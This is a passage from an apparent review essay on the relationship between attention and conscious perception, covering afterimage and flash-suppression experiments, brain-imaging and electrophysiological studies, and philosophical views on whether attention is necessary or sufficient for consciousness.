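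The replication deserves more weight than the original because it was larger and was designed to fix the original's shortcomings. But it does not show that the 2010 result was a fluke, because other teams had also found that attention weakens afterimages. The laboratories may have differed in some way that none of them controlled for.

One possible explanation is how steadily people held their gaze. Afterimages form best when the eyes keep still, and a demanding task at the centre of the screen gives people a reason to keep looking there. If people who attended to the adaptor let their eyes drift, their afterimages would have been weaker for a reason unrelated to attention. People told to attend to the adaptor may also have kept attending to its afterimage, which Lou found makes it disappear sooner. Either habit could have been stronger in one group of observers than in another.

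Duration is also a delicate measure, because it depends on when a person decides that a faint image has gone. Suppose an afterimage starts at strength S and fades exponentially, and the person stops seeing it at a threshold θ. Its duration is

D = τ · ln(S / θ)

Here τ sets how fast the afterimage fades, and Tsuchiya's fading patch had a τ of 5 seconds. With that value, halving S or doubling θ shortens the afterimage by the same amount, 5 · ln 2, or about 3.5 seconds. So we can't tell from a change in duration whether the afterimage was weaker or the person needed a stronger one to keep saying "I see it".

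The 2017 result also reopens the question that Tsuchiya's control had seemed to settle. If attention lengthens afterimages, and people attend less to an adaptor they cannot see, reduced attention could explain some of the effect that researchers had attributed to awareness.

### Two channels in the visual system

Jan Brascamp, van Boxtel and two colleagues proposed in 2010 that attention and awareness act on two kinds of neural channel. Neurons in phase-sensitive channels, typical of early processing, respond to stripes only when the light and dark bars fall in particular places. Neurons in phase-insensitive channels, more typical of higher areas, respond to stripes of the right width and tilt wherever the bars fall.

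Adaptation in the two channels should have opposite effects on an afterimage. When phase-sensitive neurons adapt, the neurons that prefer the reverse arrangement of light and dark become relatively more active, which produces the afterimage. When phase-insensitive neurons adapt, the visual system becomes less sensitive to all stripes of that kind, including those in the afterimage, so the afterimage becomes harder to see. In the formula, phase-sensitive adaptation raises S and phase-insensitive adaptation raises θ.

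Attention and awareness could then both strengthen the responses in both channels and still change the afterimage's duration in opposite directions. If awareness raises S by 40% and θ by 20%, and τ is 5 seconds, the afterimage lasts about 0.8 seconds longer (5 · ln(1.4/1.2)). If attention raises S by 20% and θ by 40%, the afterimage is shorter by the same amount. But if attention raises S by 50% and θ still by 40%, the afterimage lasts about 0.3 seconds longer. A moderate change in the balance between S and θ is therefore enough to turn the 2010 result into the 2017 one.

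That flexibility is also a weakness, because the account can fit either result after the fact. It does better at explaining the effect of stripe width, since broad and fine stripes could plausibly load the two channels differently. *Consciousness and attention* reports that hiding the adaptor shortens afterimages only when the stripes are broad, and lengthens them when the stripes are fine. Tsuchiya and Koch had likewise found a weaker afterimage with broad stripes and no reduction with finer ones.

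Brascamp and colleagues found that the effects of attention and awareness were correlated in the phase-insensitive channels but not in the phase-sensitive ones. They concluded that the two act independently at early stages of vision and converge later. The evidence for early independence is weaker than the evidence for a shared influence later, because noisy measurements can hide a real correlation.

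### A model with two stages

*Different signal enhancement pathways of attention and consciousness underlie perception in humans* (Van Boxtel, 2017) measured afterimage durations across the whole range of adaptor contrasts, which reveals more than testing a single contrast. Awareness produced contrast gain, as if the adaptor had a higher contrast, while attention produced response gain, which multiplies the response at every contrast. Van Boxtel explained both effects with two stages of normalization, in which a neuron's drive is divided by pooled activity. In this explanation, awareness acts only at the first stage and attention only at the second.

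A simplified version, without exponents, shows how this works. The first stage turns the adaptor's contrast c into a response r, and the second turns r into the duration D:

r = v · c / (v · c + σ₁)

D = α · a · r / (a · r + σ₂)

The factor v is larger when the person sees the adaptor, and a is larger when the person attends to it. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ set how soon each stage levels off, and α sets the scale in seconds. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

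D = α · [a / (a + σ₂)] · c / (c + h), where h = (σ₁ / v) · σ₂ / (a + σ₂)

The longest possible afterimage is α · a / (a + σ₂), and h is the contrast that produces half of it. Awareness changes only h, so its effect is pure contrast gain. Attention raises the maximum. If σ₂ is large compared with a, attention hardly changes h, so its effect is close to pure response gain, even though both factors multiply the input to a stage.

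For illustration, suppose α is 30 seconds, σ₁ is 0.4 and σ₂ is 4. Seeing the adaptor raises v from 1 to 4, and attending to it raises a from 1 to 2.

| Adaptor | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, unattended | 1.4 s | 4.5 s |
| Visible, unattended | 3.3 s | 5.6 s |
| Hidden, attended | 2.7 s | 7.9 s |
| Visible, attended | 6.0 s | 9.4 s |

When the adaptor is hidden and unattended, adding awareness more than doubles the afterimage's duration at low contrast but lengthens it by only 22% at full contrast. Adding attention instead lengthens it by 91% at low contrast and 74% at full contrast.

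In this version both factors lengthen the afterimage, as they did in the replication. Reproducing the 2010 result would need another assumption, such as adaptation in the second stage that makes the afterimage harder to see. So the case for separate stages depends on how each effect changes with contrast, and it could hold even if attention and awareness always work in the same direction.

The weak point of the two-stage account is that one stage might be enough. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, a boost spread over the whole stimulus produces contrast gain, while a boost confined to part of it produces mostly response gain. Flash suppression usually covers the entire adaptor, but people may attend to only part of it. An experiment could test this explanation by hiding only the middle of a large adaptor, or by having people attend to all of it. If the kind of gain depended on the size of the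 region, the second stage would be unnecessary.

The model also treats flash suppression as a change in awareness. If the first stage is where one eye's signals inhibit the other's, then v measures how much of the adaptor's signal remains after that inhibition. The same inhibition could also determine whether the person sees the adaptor, and seeing it might not itself affect the afterimage.

### Aftereffects of tilt, size and faces

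Adaptation also changes how later objects look, and suppression does not affect all of these aftereffects in the same way. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, the tilt aftereffect survived suppression. Awareness and feature-based attention influenced it in the same direction, whereas they reportedly have opposite effects on afterimages.

In *Size Aftereffects Are Eliminated When Adaptor Stimuli Are Prevented from Reaching Awareness*, Laycock, Sherman and colleagues (2017) found a size aftereffect when the adapting circle was visible, but no aftereffect when flash suppression hid it. This aftereffect makes a circle look larger after a smaller one and smaller after a larger one. Twelve people adapted to a small circle and twelve to a large one, for three seconds at a time. Earlier brain scans had suggested that the aftereffect begins in V1 and passes forward from there, so it had seemed likely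 to survive suppression.

According to a common interpretation of such differences, described by Laycock and colleagues, aftereffects of simple features, such as orientation, can occur without awareness, but those of complex features, such as a face's identity, require it because they depend on higher visual areas. The size result does not fit this interpretation well, unless judging size also depends on those areas.

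The strength of the signal may matter more than the complexity of the feature. To keep the circles hidden, Laycock and colleagues limited their contrast to 4%. The comparison was fair, because equally faint visible circles did produce an aftereffect, but even a small reduction in a signal that weak can stop it from causing measurable adaptation. Tsuchiya and Koch's patch had a contrast of 60%, so it could lose a quarter of its effective contrast and still leave a clear afterimage. Signals may also weaken on the way to higher areas. Moradi (2007) found with brain scans that the response to an unattended stimulus grew weaker at successive stages of vision, and suggested that early visual areas suppress invisible faces as well as unattended ones. Face aftereffects could then vanish because too little of the signal reaches the areas that recognise faces.

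Attention does not reliably affect the aftereffects of hidden adaptors either. Jung and Chong (2014) showed a moving pattern to one eye and a tilted pattern to the other, in the same place, so that binocular rivalry hid the tilted one. Participants attended to that place or to another while watching for a slight dimming of a visible pattern. Attention strengthened the aftereffect of the visible motion but not of the hidden tilt. When the moving patterns were removed and the tilted ones became visible, attention strengthened the tilt aftereffect too. This interaction between attention and visibility conflicts with Tsuchiya's small experiment, which found none. But the task directed attention to the visible competing pattern, as in Kanai and colleagues' spatial experiments.

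### What opposite effects would prove

If the 2010 result had held up, it would have been good evidence against the view that attention and awareness are the same thing. Attention shortened the afterimage at both levels of visibility, and visibility lengthened it at both levels of attention. If attention and awareness both simply strengthened one signal, the afterimage's duration would have to change direction at least twice as the signal grew, for example by falling, rising and falling again. Two separate influences are a simpler explanation. A single signal could explain one pair of opposite effects if afterimages lasted longest at some middle strength, since strengthening the signal would lengthen them up to that point and shorten them beyond it. But duration would then change direction only once, which cannot explain all four cells of the 2010 design.

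The same result would have been much weaker evidence about whether attention and awareness can occur apart. Hard exercise makes the body both produce heat and sweat. Producing heat warms the body and sweating cools it, so they are different processes, even though they happen together during hard exercise. In the same way, attention might always accompany awareness and still have its own effect on an afterimage.

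A change in an effect's direction also doesn't always mean that a different process is involved. Hiding an adaptor shortens the afterimage of broad stripes and lengthens that of fine ones, but no one concludes from this that broad and fine stripes involve different kinds of awareness. The direction depends on how the stimulus, the measure and the visual system interact.

Effects in the same direction, as in the replication, are no better as evidence that two processes are the same. *Consciousness and attention* describes a 2010 experiment by Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues that varied the visibility of a prime and spatial attention to it. Visibility and attention both increased priming. But attention to an invisible prime sped up responses when the prime and the target called for the same answer, while visibility without attention slowed responses when they called for different answers.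 Measuring only the total amount of priming would not have revealed this difference.

The failed replication therefore removes the most dramatic argument for two processes, but it doesn't support the claim that there is only one. For the question of dissociation, the individual conditions of the experiment matter more than the direction of the effects. If attention either lengthens or shortens the afterimage of a grating that nobody sees, then it has affected the processing of an unseen stimulus. Tsuchiya's evidence for this is weak because it comes from only five observers. The condition with a visible grating and attention elsewhere is another dual task, and we can't tell from the length of the afterimage how much attention the grating still received.

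## Brain recordings that vary attention and awareness separately

An afterimage appears only after the picture that caused it has gone, but brain recordings can show how attention and awareness affect the response to the picture itself. To do this, experimenters must vary the two separately, which most studies of awareness have not done. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception during binocular rivalry*, Polonsky, Blake and colleagues found that activity in V1 rose and fell as perception switched between the two eyes' images. But people may also attend more to whichever image they are seeing, and attention raises activity in V1 too.

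Suppose attention adds one unit to a brain signal and awareness adds nothing. If people attend on 80% of the trials on which they see the stimulus and on 40% of the trials on which they don't, the signal will be 0.4 units higher on average when they see it. An experimenter who compared only seen and unseen trials would mistake this difference for a sign of awareness. Comparing seen and unseen trials at the same level of attention would show no difference.

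Memory and decision-making cause similar problems. Tallon-Baudry (2012), in *On the Neural Mechanisms Subserving Consciousness and Attention*, points out that people have to remember a stimulus until they can report it, so brain areas that hold information in memory may look like areas that produce awareness. In the attentional blink, people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Researchers have used this effect both to find correlates of consciousness and to measure the limits of attention, so some overlap between the two sets of results was inevitable.

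A 2 by 2 design, like that of the 2010 afterimage study, can separate attention from awareness, and Tallon-Baudry describes three possible outcomes. If every sign of awareness in the brain depends on attention, attention is probably necessary for awareness. If the signs of attention depend on whether the person saw the stimulus, awareness probably influences attention. If attention and awareness each have some signs that the other doesn't affect, the two probably contribute separately to a later decision about whether to say "seen". Tallon-Baudry calls this the cumulative influence model and thinks it fits the evidence best.

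### Two brain-scanning studies of V1

In *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1* (2011), Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. People viewed a moving striped disc with flashing patterns around it. The disc was visible when it and the patterns went to the same eye, but flash suppression hid it when they went to different eyes. People either reported whether they could see the disc or did a demanding letter task at the centre of the screen.

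Attending to the disc almost doubled the V1 signal, according to a news report by Medindia, while the disc's visibility made no significant difference. Koch and Tsuchiya wrote in 2012 that the result meant many earlier studies had to be reinterpreted, because the V1 changes that researchers had linked to awareness might have come from attention. Watanabe was more cautious and told RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, that the "Battle of V1" was not fully settled.

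Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger (2013), in *Continuous flash suppression modulates cortical activity in early visual cortex*, used a very similar display and found the opposite result for visibility. People did a central task throughout while the researchers varied the disc's contrast. V1 responded less when the disc and the patterns were shown to different eyes. When the disc had low contrast and was invisible, the V1 signal was no higher than when the patterns appeared alone.

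In *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression*, Sterzer, Stein and colleagues (2014) give several reasons why Watanabe and colleagues might have missed this effect. Watanabe's group ran few trials, with one 16-second trial per condition in each of six to nine scanning runs. Participants also had to classify each disc as visible or invisible, so they might have called a disc "invisible" when it was merely the fainter of the two kinds. Each "invisible" block included two visible presentations, and vice versa, which would have shrunk any difference between the blocks. The later study had more trials and included some with no disc, so its result deserves more weight.

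But the drop in V1 activity is not necessarily a sign of lost awareness, because competition between the eyes can weaken V1 signals whether or not a stimulus disappears from view. Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger found the same kind of drop with high-contrast discs that people could still see, and they compare flash suppression to a reduction in the disc's contrast. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex of Anesthetized and Awake Macaques*, found that a related form of suppression slightly changed V1 activity even in anaesthetised monkeys.

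The type of stimulus matters too. Moradi and Heeger (2009), in *Inter-ocular contrast normalization in human visual cortex*, drew people's attention away from two overlapping sets of stripes with different orientations. V1 responded equally whether both sets went to one eye or one set went to each eye.

Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger did not vary attention, so their result challenges what Watanabe and colleagues concluded about awareness but not the large effect of attention. Some of that effect may come from judging and reporting, though, because people had to report on the disc only when they were attending to it.

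Sterzer and colleagues report that only about 20% of neurons in V1 and the neighbouring area V2 change their firing with what a monkey perceives during rivalry, while brain scans of people often show large changes in V1. Boynton (2011), in *Spikes, BOLD, Attention, and Awareness*, suggests several possible reasons for this difference. The scanner's signal may reflect the inputs to neurons more than their firing, include later feedback from other areas, or pool many small effects that are hard to detect in single cells. Differences in experimental design might also explain the disagreement.

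### How much of a suppressed image survives in V1

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding in macaque V1*, measured how flash suppression affects individual neurons. They used a microscope to record calcium signals, which track firing, from 3,004 orientation-tuned neurons in two awake macaques. They showed one eye a striped patch at one of 12 orientations, either alone or with flashing noise in the other eye.

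The researchers plotted the neurons' average response against the difference between the patch's orientation and the one each neuron preferred. The height of this tuning curve shows how strongly the population signals the patch's orientation. They also calculated Fisher information, which measures how precisely the responses distinguish similar orientations:

I = Σ f′(θ)² / σ(θ)²

Here f′ is how steeply a neuron's average response changes with the orientation θ, σ² is the variance of its response, and the sum runs over all the neurons.

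| Effect of flash suppression | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in tuning-curve height, all neurons | 84% | 61% |
| Fall in neurons preferring the patch's eye | 78% | 42% |
| Fall in neurons with no strong eye preference | 86% | 68% |
| Neurons preferring the noise's eye | Tuning abolished | Tuning abolished |
| Fisher information remaining, near the preferred orientation | 29% | 43% |
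| Correct classification of 12 orientations, before and after | 89.5%, 81.7% | 91.5%, 90.4% |

For a small difference in orientation, d-prime is proportional to the square root of Fisher information, so an ideal observer's d-prime would fall to about 54% of its original value in Monkey A and 66% in Monkey B.

A computer classifier could still identify the orientation on most trials, whereas guessing would be right on 8.3% of them. It could combine small differences across many neurons, and the researchers had trained it on responses recorded under suppression. Later visual areas may not be able to use those weakened signals as well as the classifier could. When the researchers trained a neural network to redraw the patch from the V1 responses, suppression made the images much worse for Monkey A but had much less effect for Monkey B.

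These monkeys only had to keep looking at a central spot, so nobody knows whether the patch was invisible to them. Its contrast was fairly high, so they may have seen it at times. The researchers also compared suppression with the patch shown alone, rather than with the patch and noise shown to the same eye. This comparison measures the full effect of adding the noise but does not separate competition between the eyes from ordinary masking.

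The recordings still help explain the mixed evidence on attention to hidden images. V1 seems to keep enough information about a hidden image's orientation for attention to tilt to act on, as in Kanai and colleagues' experiments with hidden stripes. Such a degraded signal is harder to reconcile with claims that the meaning of a hidden word or the category of a hidden object survives.

As with Yang and Liao's pupil measurements, an effect of attention that shrinks in proportion to the signal would be hard to detect. If the noise stayed the same, an experiment would need about 40 times as many trials to detect the effect equally well with a signal cut by 84%, and between six and seven times as many with a signal cut by 61%.

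### When signs of attention and awareness appear

Scanners measure slow changes in blood flow, so researchers who want to know *when* attention and awareness affect the brain record its magnetic or electrical activity instead. In a 2008 experiment, Valentin Wyart and Tallon-Baudry used an arrow to direct people's attention to one side of the screen. They then showed a faint striped patch, which people saw only some of the time.

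The researchers analysed gamma activity, fast rhythms of roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second. Higher-frequency gamma activity was stronger when people attended to the patch, whether or not they saw it, while lower-frequency gamma activity was stronger when they saw it, regardless of attention. Both effects came more than 200 milliseconds after the patch appeared. Attention and awareness were therefore linked to different gamma frequencies, even though people were more likely to report seeing the patch when it appeared where they were attending.

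In *Early dissociation between neural signatures of endogenous spatial attention and perceptual awareness*, Wyart, Dehaene and Tallon-Baudry (2012) looked for earlier effects. An arrow pointed left or right, and 600 milliseconds later a striped patch appeared for 17 milliseconds. The patch was on the indicated side 65% of the time. A ring-shaped mask followed 50 milliseconds after the patch's onset. The 12 people analysed reported 51% of the patches and said "present" on 11% of trials without a patch.

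| Time after the patch appeared | Effect on the brain's magnetic signals |
|---|---|
| 90–110 ms | Stronger response to attended patches at the back of the head, whether people detected or missed them |
| 110–130 ms | Stronger response to detected patches, mainly over the temporal lobe, whether they were on the attended side or not |
| From 220 ms | Stronger response to detected patches over the temporal and frontal lobes |
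| 220–450 ms | Attention shifts to patches on the unattended side, earlier and more strongly if people detected them |

The early attention effect was significant even for missed patches alone. This is good evidence that attention changes how the brain processes stimuli that people say they did not see. However, people were cautious about saying "present", so they may have dimly seen some of the patches they missed. The last row suggests that awareness can also influence attention. Wyart and colleagues think that detecting a patch in an unexpected place draws attention there.

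The evidence that attention did not affect awareness is weaker. People detected 49.0% of patches on the attended side and 49.5% on the other, but their d-prime, a measure of sensitivity, was 1.40 on the attended side and 1.21 on the other. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5 for the difference in d-prime, so attention could have improved detection appreciably. People also had little need of attention to pick out the patch, because nothing competed with it and the mask showed them which side it had been on.

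Chen, Wang and colleagues (2017), a different team from the one that recorded the macaques, tested attention to colour in *Dissociable Electroencephalograph Correlates of Visual Awareness and Feature-Based Attention*. Sixteen people watched red and green dots rotate in opposite directions and tried to detect a slight change in the speed of one set. A red or green circle flashed first to draw attention automatically to that colour. People judged the speed change about 10 milliseconds faster when it was in the cued colour, but did not detect it significantly more often.

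Awareness of the change was associated with differences in the brain's electrical activity at 0–50, 150–200 and 750–800 milliseconds after the cue. Attention was associated with a difference only at 750–800 milliseconds. The dots did not appear until 100 milliseconds after the cue, so the earliest difference associated with awareness came before them. It may reflect a brain state that made people more likely to notice the change or to say that they had.

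The evidence for the attention effect is weak, so it adds little to the case for separate timing. The researchers tested for the effect in seven time windows without correcting for the number of windows. If attention had no effect, seven independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time. The researchers also did not find the effects of colour attention that earlier studies had reported at 150 to 300 milliseconds, and they acknowledge that their experiment may have lacked sensitivity.

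### From separate signatures to separate processes

Koch argues in *Consciousness Does Not Reside Here* that Watanabe and colleagues' experiment and related ones refute the idea that consciousness and attention are the same. The later findings on V1 weaken that evidence, but the magnetic recordings still support the distinction. In the 2008 and 2012 studies, attention and detection affected different signals in the same people viewing physically identical patches, which would be hard to explain if consciousness and attention were one process.

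It is less clear that the second signal reflects awareness. Even when patches are physically identical, noise in the nervous system makes the evidence for some of them stronger. In the standard signal detection model, people report a patch when the evidence for it exceeds a criterion. If they report half of the patches, that criterion equals the average strength of the evidence from a real patch, and the evidence averages 1.6 standard deviations stronger for detected patches than for missed ones. Any brain area that carries this evidence will therefore respond differently to detected and missed patches, even if its activity is entirely unconscious.

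This could explain the effect at 110–130 milliseconds. In that period, the brain also responded differently to a missed patch than to no patch, so the signal partly followed what was on the screen. Wyart and colleagues suggest this early signal may make later reports more likely without being the experience itself. From 220 milliseconds, missed and absent patches produced the same response, so the later signal matched people's reports better. But this closer match also makes the later signal harder to separate from the decision to report the patch.

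Expectation is another complication, because an arrow that is right 65% of the time changes where people expect the patch as well as where they attend. Lucia Melloni and colleagues reported in 2011 that expectations change the form and timing of the brain's electrical signs of awareness. A 20-millisecond gap in one experiment may therefore not reflect a fixed order of processing.

As with the afterimages, evidence that attention and awareness are separate processes does not show that either can occur without the other. The timing in the 2012 study fits the idea that attention is a gateway to awareness, because attention's effects in the brain came first. The better evidence against this idea is that attention strengthened the early response equally for detected and missed patches, which suggests that the extra strength did not determine whether people saw a patch.

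It doesn't show that people could have seen the patches without attention. They knew that 35% of patches would appear on the side the arrow didn't point to, so they had good reason to keep some attention there, as in a dual task.

Wyart and colleagues limit their conclusion to displays like theirs, in which nothing competes with the patch. In a crowded display, attention also has to settle the competition between stimuli, and they think this may limit how much people can report. A test that withdrew attention in steps would therefore be more informative with distractors around the patch.

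## Four views of how attention and consciousness are related

The experiments described so far bear on whether attention is necessary for consciousness, meaning that people attend to everything they are conscious of, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that people are conscious of everything they attend to. Researchers have defended all four combinations of answers to these two questions.

| Is attention necessary? | Is it sufficient? | What would refute the view |
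|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A clear case of either one without the other |
| Yes | No | Someone experiences a thing that gets no attention |
| No | Yes | Someone attends to a thing without experiencing it |
| No | No | No single case; critics would have to explain away every proposed exception to one of the two claims |

Each "No" in the table is a claim that exceptions exist, so critics can also attack the two mixed views by explaining away the exceptions those views accept.

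### Prinz: attention is what makes perception conscious

Jesse Prinz answers yes to both questions. The brain represents a scene at several levels. Early levels register isolated edges and small differences between the two eyes' images, an intermediate level represents surfaces and shapes as they look from the viewer's position, and late levels represent shapes regardless of that position. Prinz thinks people experience only what the intermediate level represents. According to Mole's (2013) review of Prinz's book *The Conscious Brain*, Prinz holds that an intermediate-level representation becomes conscious when and only when it becomes available to working memory, the short-term store that supports deliberate thought and action. He calls the process that makes it available "attention" and thinks neurons carry it out by firing together at gamma frequencies.

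De Brigard and Prinz distinguish seeing a thing from noticing what it is. On their view, a person sees a thing when information about it is available to working memory, and notices what it is when that information is stored there.

1. When a task uses up people's attention, they often fail to see things in plain view.
2. In the same conditions they do see things that capture attention, such as their own name or a smiley face.
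3. Attention and consciousness also resemble each other in other ways. Both are selective, for example, and a sudden event can seize either.
4. All the varieties of attending, such as searching, tracking and staying vigilant, make perceptual information available to working memory.
5. The best explanation is that perceptual representations are conscious when and only when they are available to working memory.

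De Brigard and Prinz infer their conclusion from a correlation and present it as a provisional hypothesis. They leave open whether attention causes consciousness or the two are the same process.

An experiment by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme challenges the claim that attention is necessary for consciousness. People saw a ring of items for half a second, then a grey screen, then the ring again, sometimes with one item changed. An orange bar marked the item they had to judge. They were 100% correct when the bar appeared with the first ring, 88% correct when it appeared during the grey screen, and 60% correct when it appeared with the second ring. Lamme concluded from the 88% result that people had been conscious of every item before the bar drew their attention to one.

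De Brigard and Prinz reply that people spread their attention over the whole ring, making every item available to working memory, but the second ring overwrote most of the items before people could store them. The same reply works against Block's argument that people experience more colours than working memory can hold, since Prinz can agree that most of the colours never entered working memory. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because an item counts as attended if a cue could have brought it into working memory, and people cannot report the items that no cue could retrieve.

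One experiment tests more directly the claim that attention is sufficient for consciousness. David Soto and two colleagues reported in 2011 that people could judge whether a visible pattern was tilted relative to an earlier, masked pattern they had not seen. They concluded that working memory can hold unconscious information. Prinz answers that the masked pattern was held in a different store, "fragile" visual short-term memory, which researchers can disrupt separately from working memory.

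Mole points out that this reply limits how Prinz can define working memory. Prinz does not deny that the hidden pattern influenced deliberate judgements, so he cannot define working memory simply as whatever store supports them. He has to identify it as a particular system in the brain. Mole thinks Prinz needs to do this anyway, because a definition in terms of deliberate control might tacitly assume a conscious person doing the controlling. For example, one patient, whose brain damage made her ignore everything on her left, consistently preferred a picture of a house to a picture of the same house with flames on the left, though she saw no difference between them. The unseen flames, together with her beliefs and desires, guided her choice, and it is hard to explain why this was not deliberate control without saying that she was unaware of the flames.

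Tying Prinz's theory to one brain system makes it easier to test. If researchers found that this system represented the orientation of an unseen pattern at the intermediate level, the theory would be wrong.

### Cohen and colleagues: attention is necessary but not sufficient

Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012), in *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, accept that attention can act on things people never see. They deny that anyone has shown that people can be conscious of something without attending to it. Their argument is mainly about what evidence would show this.

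1. Attention changes how the brain processes some stimuli that stay unconscious, so it is not sufficient.
2. If people still see a stimulus during one demanding task, this does not show that the stimulus needs no attention. The task may leave some attention free, or use a different pool of it.
3. A stimulus that needs no attention should therefore survive every established way of withdrawing attention. At a minimum, these are inattentional blindness, the attentional blink, change blindness and dual tasks.
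4. Scene gist, animals, faces and pop-out features each fail at least one of these tests.
5. There is therefore no good evidence of consciousness without attention, and the evidence fits the view that attention is necessary.

Cohen's own 2011 experiments supplied much of the evidence on gist. Of the people tracking discs, 64% entirely missed the scene, as did 50% of those monitoring a stream of letters and numbers. Once the experimenters told them to look for a scene, the two groups classified it correctly 96% and 93% of the time, respectively.

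These effects are large, but the four tests are not equally good tests of experience. Change blindness is the weakest because, as De Brigard and Prinz note, people who miss a change are conscious of the picture both before and after it. Step 5 also doesn't follow from step 4, since people who miss a faint, brief face under heavy load might still notice a large, vivid one. Cohen and colleagues add that researchers may develop further tests, which even a stimulus that passed all four might fail.

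Cohen and colleagues themselves raise the hardest case for their view. Someone who drops a hammer on her foot will feel it whatever she is doing. They say that the blow first draws bottom-up attention and then becomes conscious. Their opponents say that she feels the pain first and then attends to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that no testable prediction separates the two accounts, and they base their argument on stimuli that researchers can study in the laboratory.

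*The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* reports an experiment on whether people notice their own eye movements. Reported awareness varied although the measure of attention did not. The researchers found this puzzling on the view that a thing becomes conscious once it gets enough attention. Cohen and colleagues claim only that a thing cannot become conscious without enough attention. Everyone in the experiment may have had enough, and something else may have made the difference. The result therefore counts against treating attention as the usual deciding factor, but not against its being necessary.

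Noah and Mangun (2020), in *Recent evidence that attention is necessary, but not sufficient, for conscious perception*, reviewed five years of experiments and called the view in their title the leading consensus. It is probably the most popular of the four views, but "consensus" is too strong a word. Tsuchiya, Block and Koch (2012), in *Top-down attention and consciousness*, praised Cohen and colleagues' summary of the evidence but rejected their conclusion.

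The philosopher Carlos Montemayor and the cognitive scientist Harry Haladjian also reject the idea that attention and consciousness are identical. They place theories on a spectrum according to how much dissociation each requires. In *Consequences of the dissociation between consciousness and attention*, they argue from the unity of experience. Someone who smells a flower and sees its colours has a single experience of both. Access to the smell and the colours does not by itself explain why they form one experience, so Montemayor and Haladjian conclude that consciousness cannot simply be attention spread across the senses. If sound, this argument counts against identity, but it does not show that people can be conscious of the flower without attending to it, so it is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' view.

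### Mole and Smithies: attention is sufficient but not necessary

In 2008 Mole defended what he took to be the common-sense view, that people are conscious of everything they attend to but also experience many things in the background. On this view, attending to something is a way of being conscious of it that puts it in the foreground.

The view does not require people to be conscious of a thing before they attend to it. Someone may notice the dust on a bookshelf only when she attends to the shelf, for example. The view also does not require people to know what drew their attention. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Yantis, people found a target faster if it appeared more abruptly than the other items. They were conscious of the target but did not seem to realise that anything had appeared abruptly.

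In *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness*, Smithies argues that attention requires consciousness. Here is the argument with its supporting steps filled in.

1. Attention is what makes information fully accessible for the rational control of thought and action.
2. Information is accessible in this way only if the person can treat it as a reason for believing or doing something.
3. A person can treat something as a reason only if introspection can reveal it to her when she reflects on what to believe or do.
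4. Introspection cannot reveal unconscious visual information.
5. So people attend only to things they are conscious of.

The word "rational" is essential because unconscious information can also control action. Smithies describes a patient, D. F., who cannot see shapes or orientations but can post a card through a tilted slot. Visual information about the tilt guides her hand without any prompting, but she cannot report the tilt, and Smithies holds that it is not a reason she has for turning the card. He says the same about a person imagined by Block, whose unconscious vision leads him to form confident beliefs about things in his blind field. Smithies thinks confidence alone would not justify those beliefs, any more than it justifies a lucky guess.

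Step 3 is the most doubtful. Many philosophers think a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the person cannot tell by introspection that the process is reliable. On their view, Block's imagined person might have justified beliefs without any experience, and the argument fails.

Mole and Smithies also need to explain inattentional blindness while still holding that people can be conscious of things they aren't attending to. Mole suggests that people can see the changing part of a picture but can't form the thought "that thing is changing" until they attend to it. Smithies says that people may experience unattended objects without being able to use the experience in thought, speech or action. They couldn't introspect on the experience either, which would explain why they insist they saw nothing.

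This explanation fits some cases poorly. Smithies cites a study in which pilots in a flight simulator failed to react to another aircraft blocking the runway just before they landed. He argues that the pilots cannot have seen it and then forgotten it, because they would have reacted when they saw it. But if they did experience the aircraft, the experience did not affect anything they did, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence for it. Smithies admits that there may be limits in principle on finding out how much people experience without attention.

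The hidden rectangles in Norman and colleagues' experiment are the hardest case for the claim that attention is sufficient for consciousness, and Mole abandoned that claim in 2014 because of them. He argued that they also refute Smithies's theory, because the people in the experiment had no rational access to the rectangles, and any belief they formed about them would have been a hunch. Smithies could reply that, because they lacked this access, they were not attending to the rectangles, and that some other brain process was performing part of attention's function. He warns that a reply of this kind can turn into a dispute about words unless conscious attention does something that its unconscious substitute cannot. He proposes rational access as that difference, so the reply depends on step 3.

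### Koch, Tsuchiya and van Boxtel: each can occur without the other

Koch and Tsuchiya, and later van Boxtel, argue that top-down attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. They argue that the two have different functions, and they cite experiments as evidence that each can occur without the other.

1. Attention selects part of the incoming information, while consciousness gives the organism a summary of its situation that it can use for planning. Processes with such different functions need not always occur together.
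2. Top-down attention changes the effects of some words, digits and patterns that nobody sees.
3. People see some scenes and faces while a demanding task leaves little top-down attention for them.
4. So top-down attention and consciousness are distinct processes, and each can occur without the other.

Step 2 has much better support than step 3, which treats "little" attention as if it were none. Cohen and colleagues also object that restricting the claim to top-down attention does not help, because people miss scenes, faces and pop-out features in the attentional blink even though they are deliberately looking for them.

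Defenders can point to brain recordings that seem to avoid the problem of how well people perform. Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo showed people masked letters at different positions and varied both how visible the letters were and which ones people had to select. Seeing a letter made the electrical signal at the back of the head more negative, peaking around 200 milliseconds. This difference began earlier than the one linked to selecting a letter, and at first it did not depend on which letters people had to select.

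De Brigard and Prinz reply that a letter can receive attention even when it is not selected. People probably spread some attention over the whole display, and the early signal may show only that a letter was detectable. This reply is fair because the experiment compared more attention with less. Cohen and colleagues make a different objection to the magnetic recordings by Wyart and Tallon-Baudry. They say that because the arrow did not improve people's performance, the signal attributed to attention might reflect only the arrow. But if the arrow did not shift attention, the recordings cannot support the view that attention is necessary for consciousness either.

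Koch and his colleagues have the most trouble explaining why some people missed the scenes in Cohen's 2011 experiments. Their best reply is that failing to report a scene shows a failure of access, and that other people did report it. This reply keeps their view possible but does not establish it.

### One finding, three definitions

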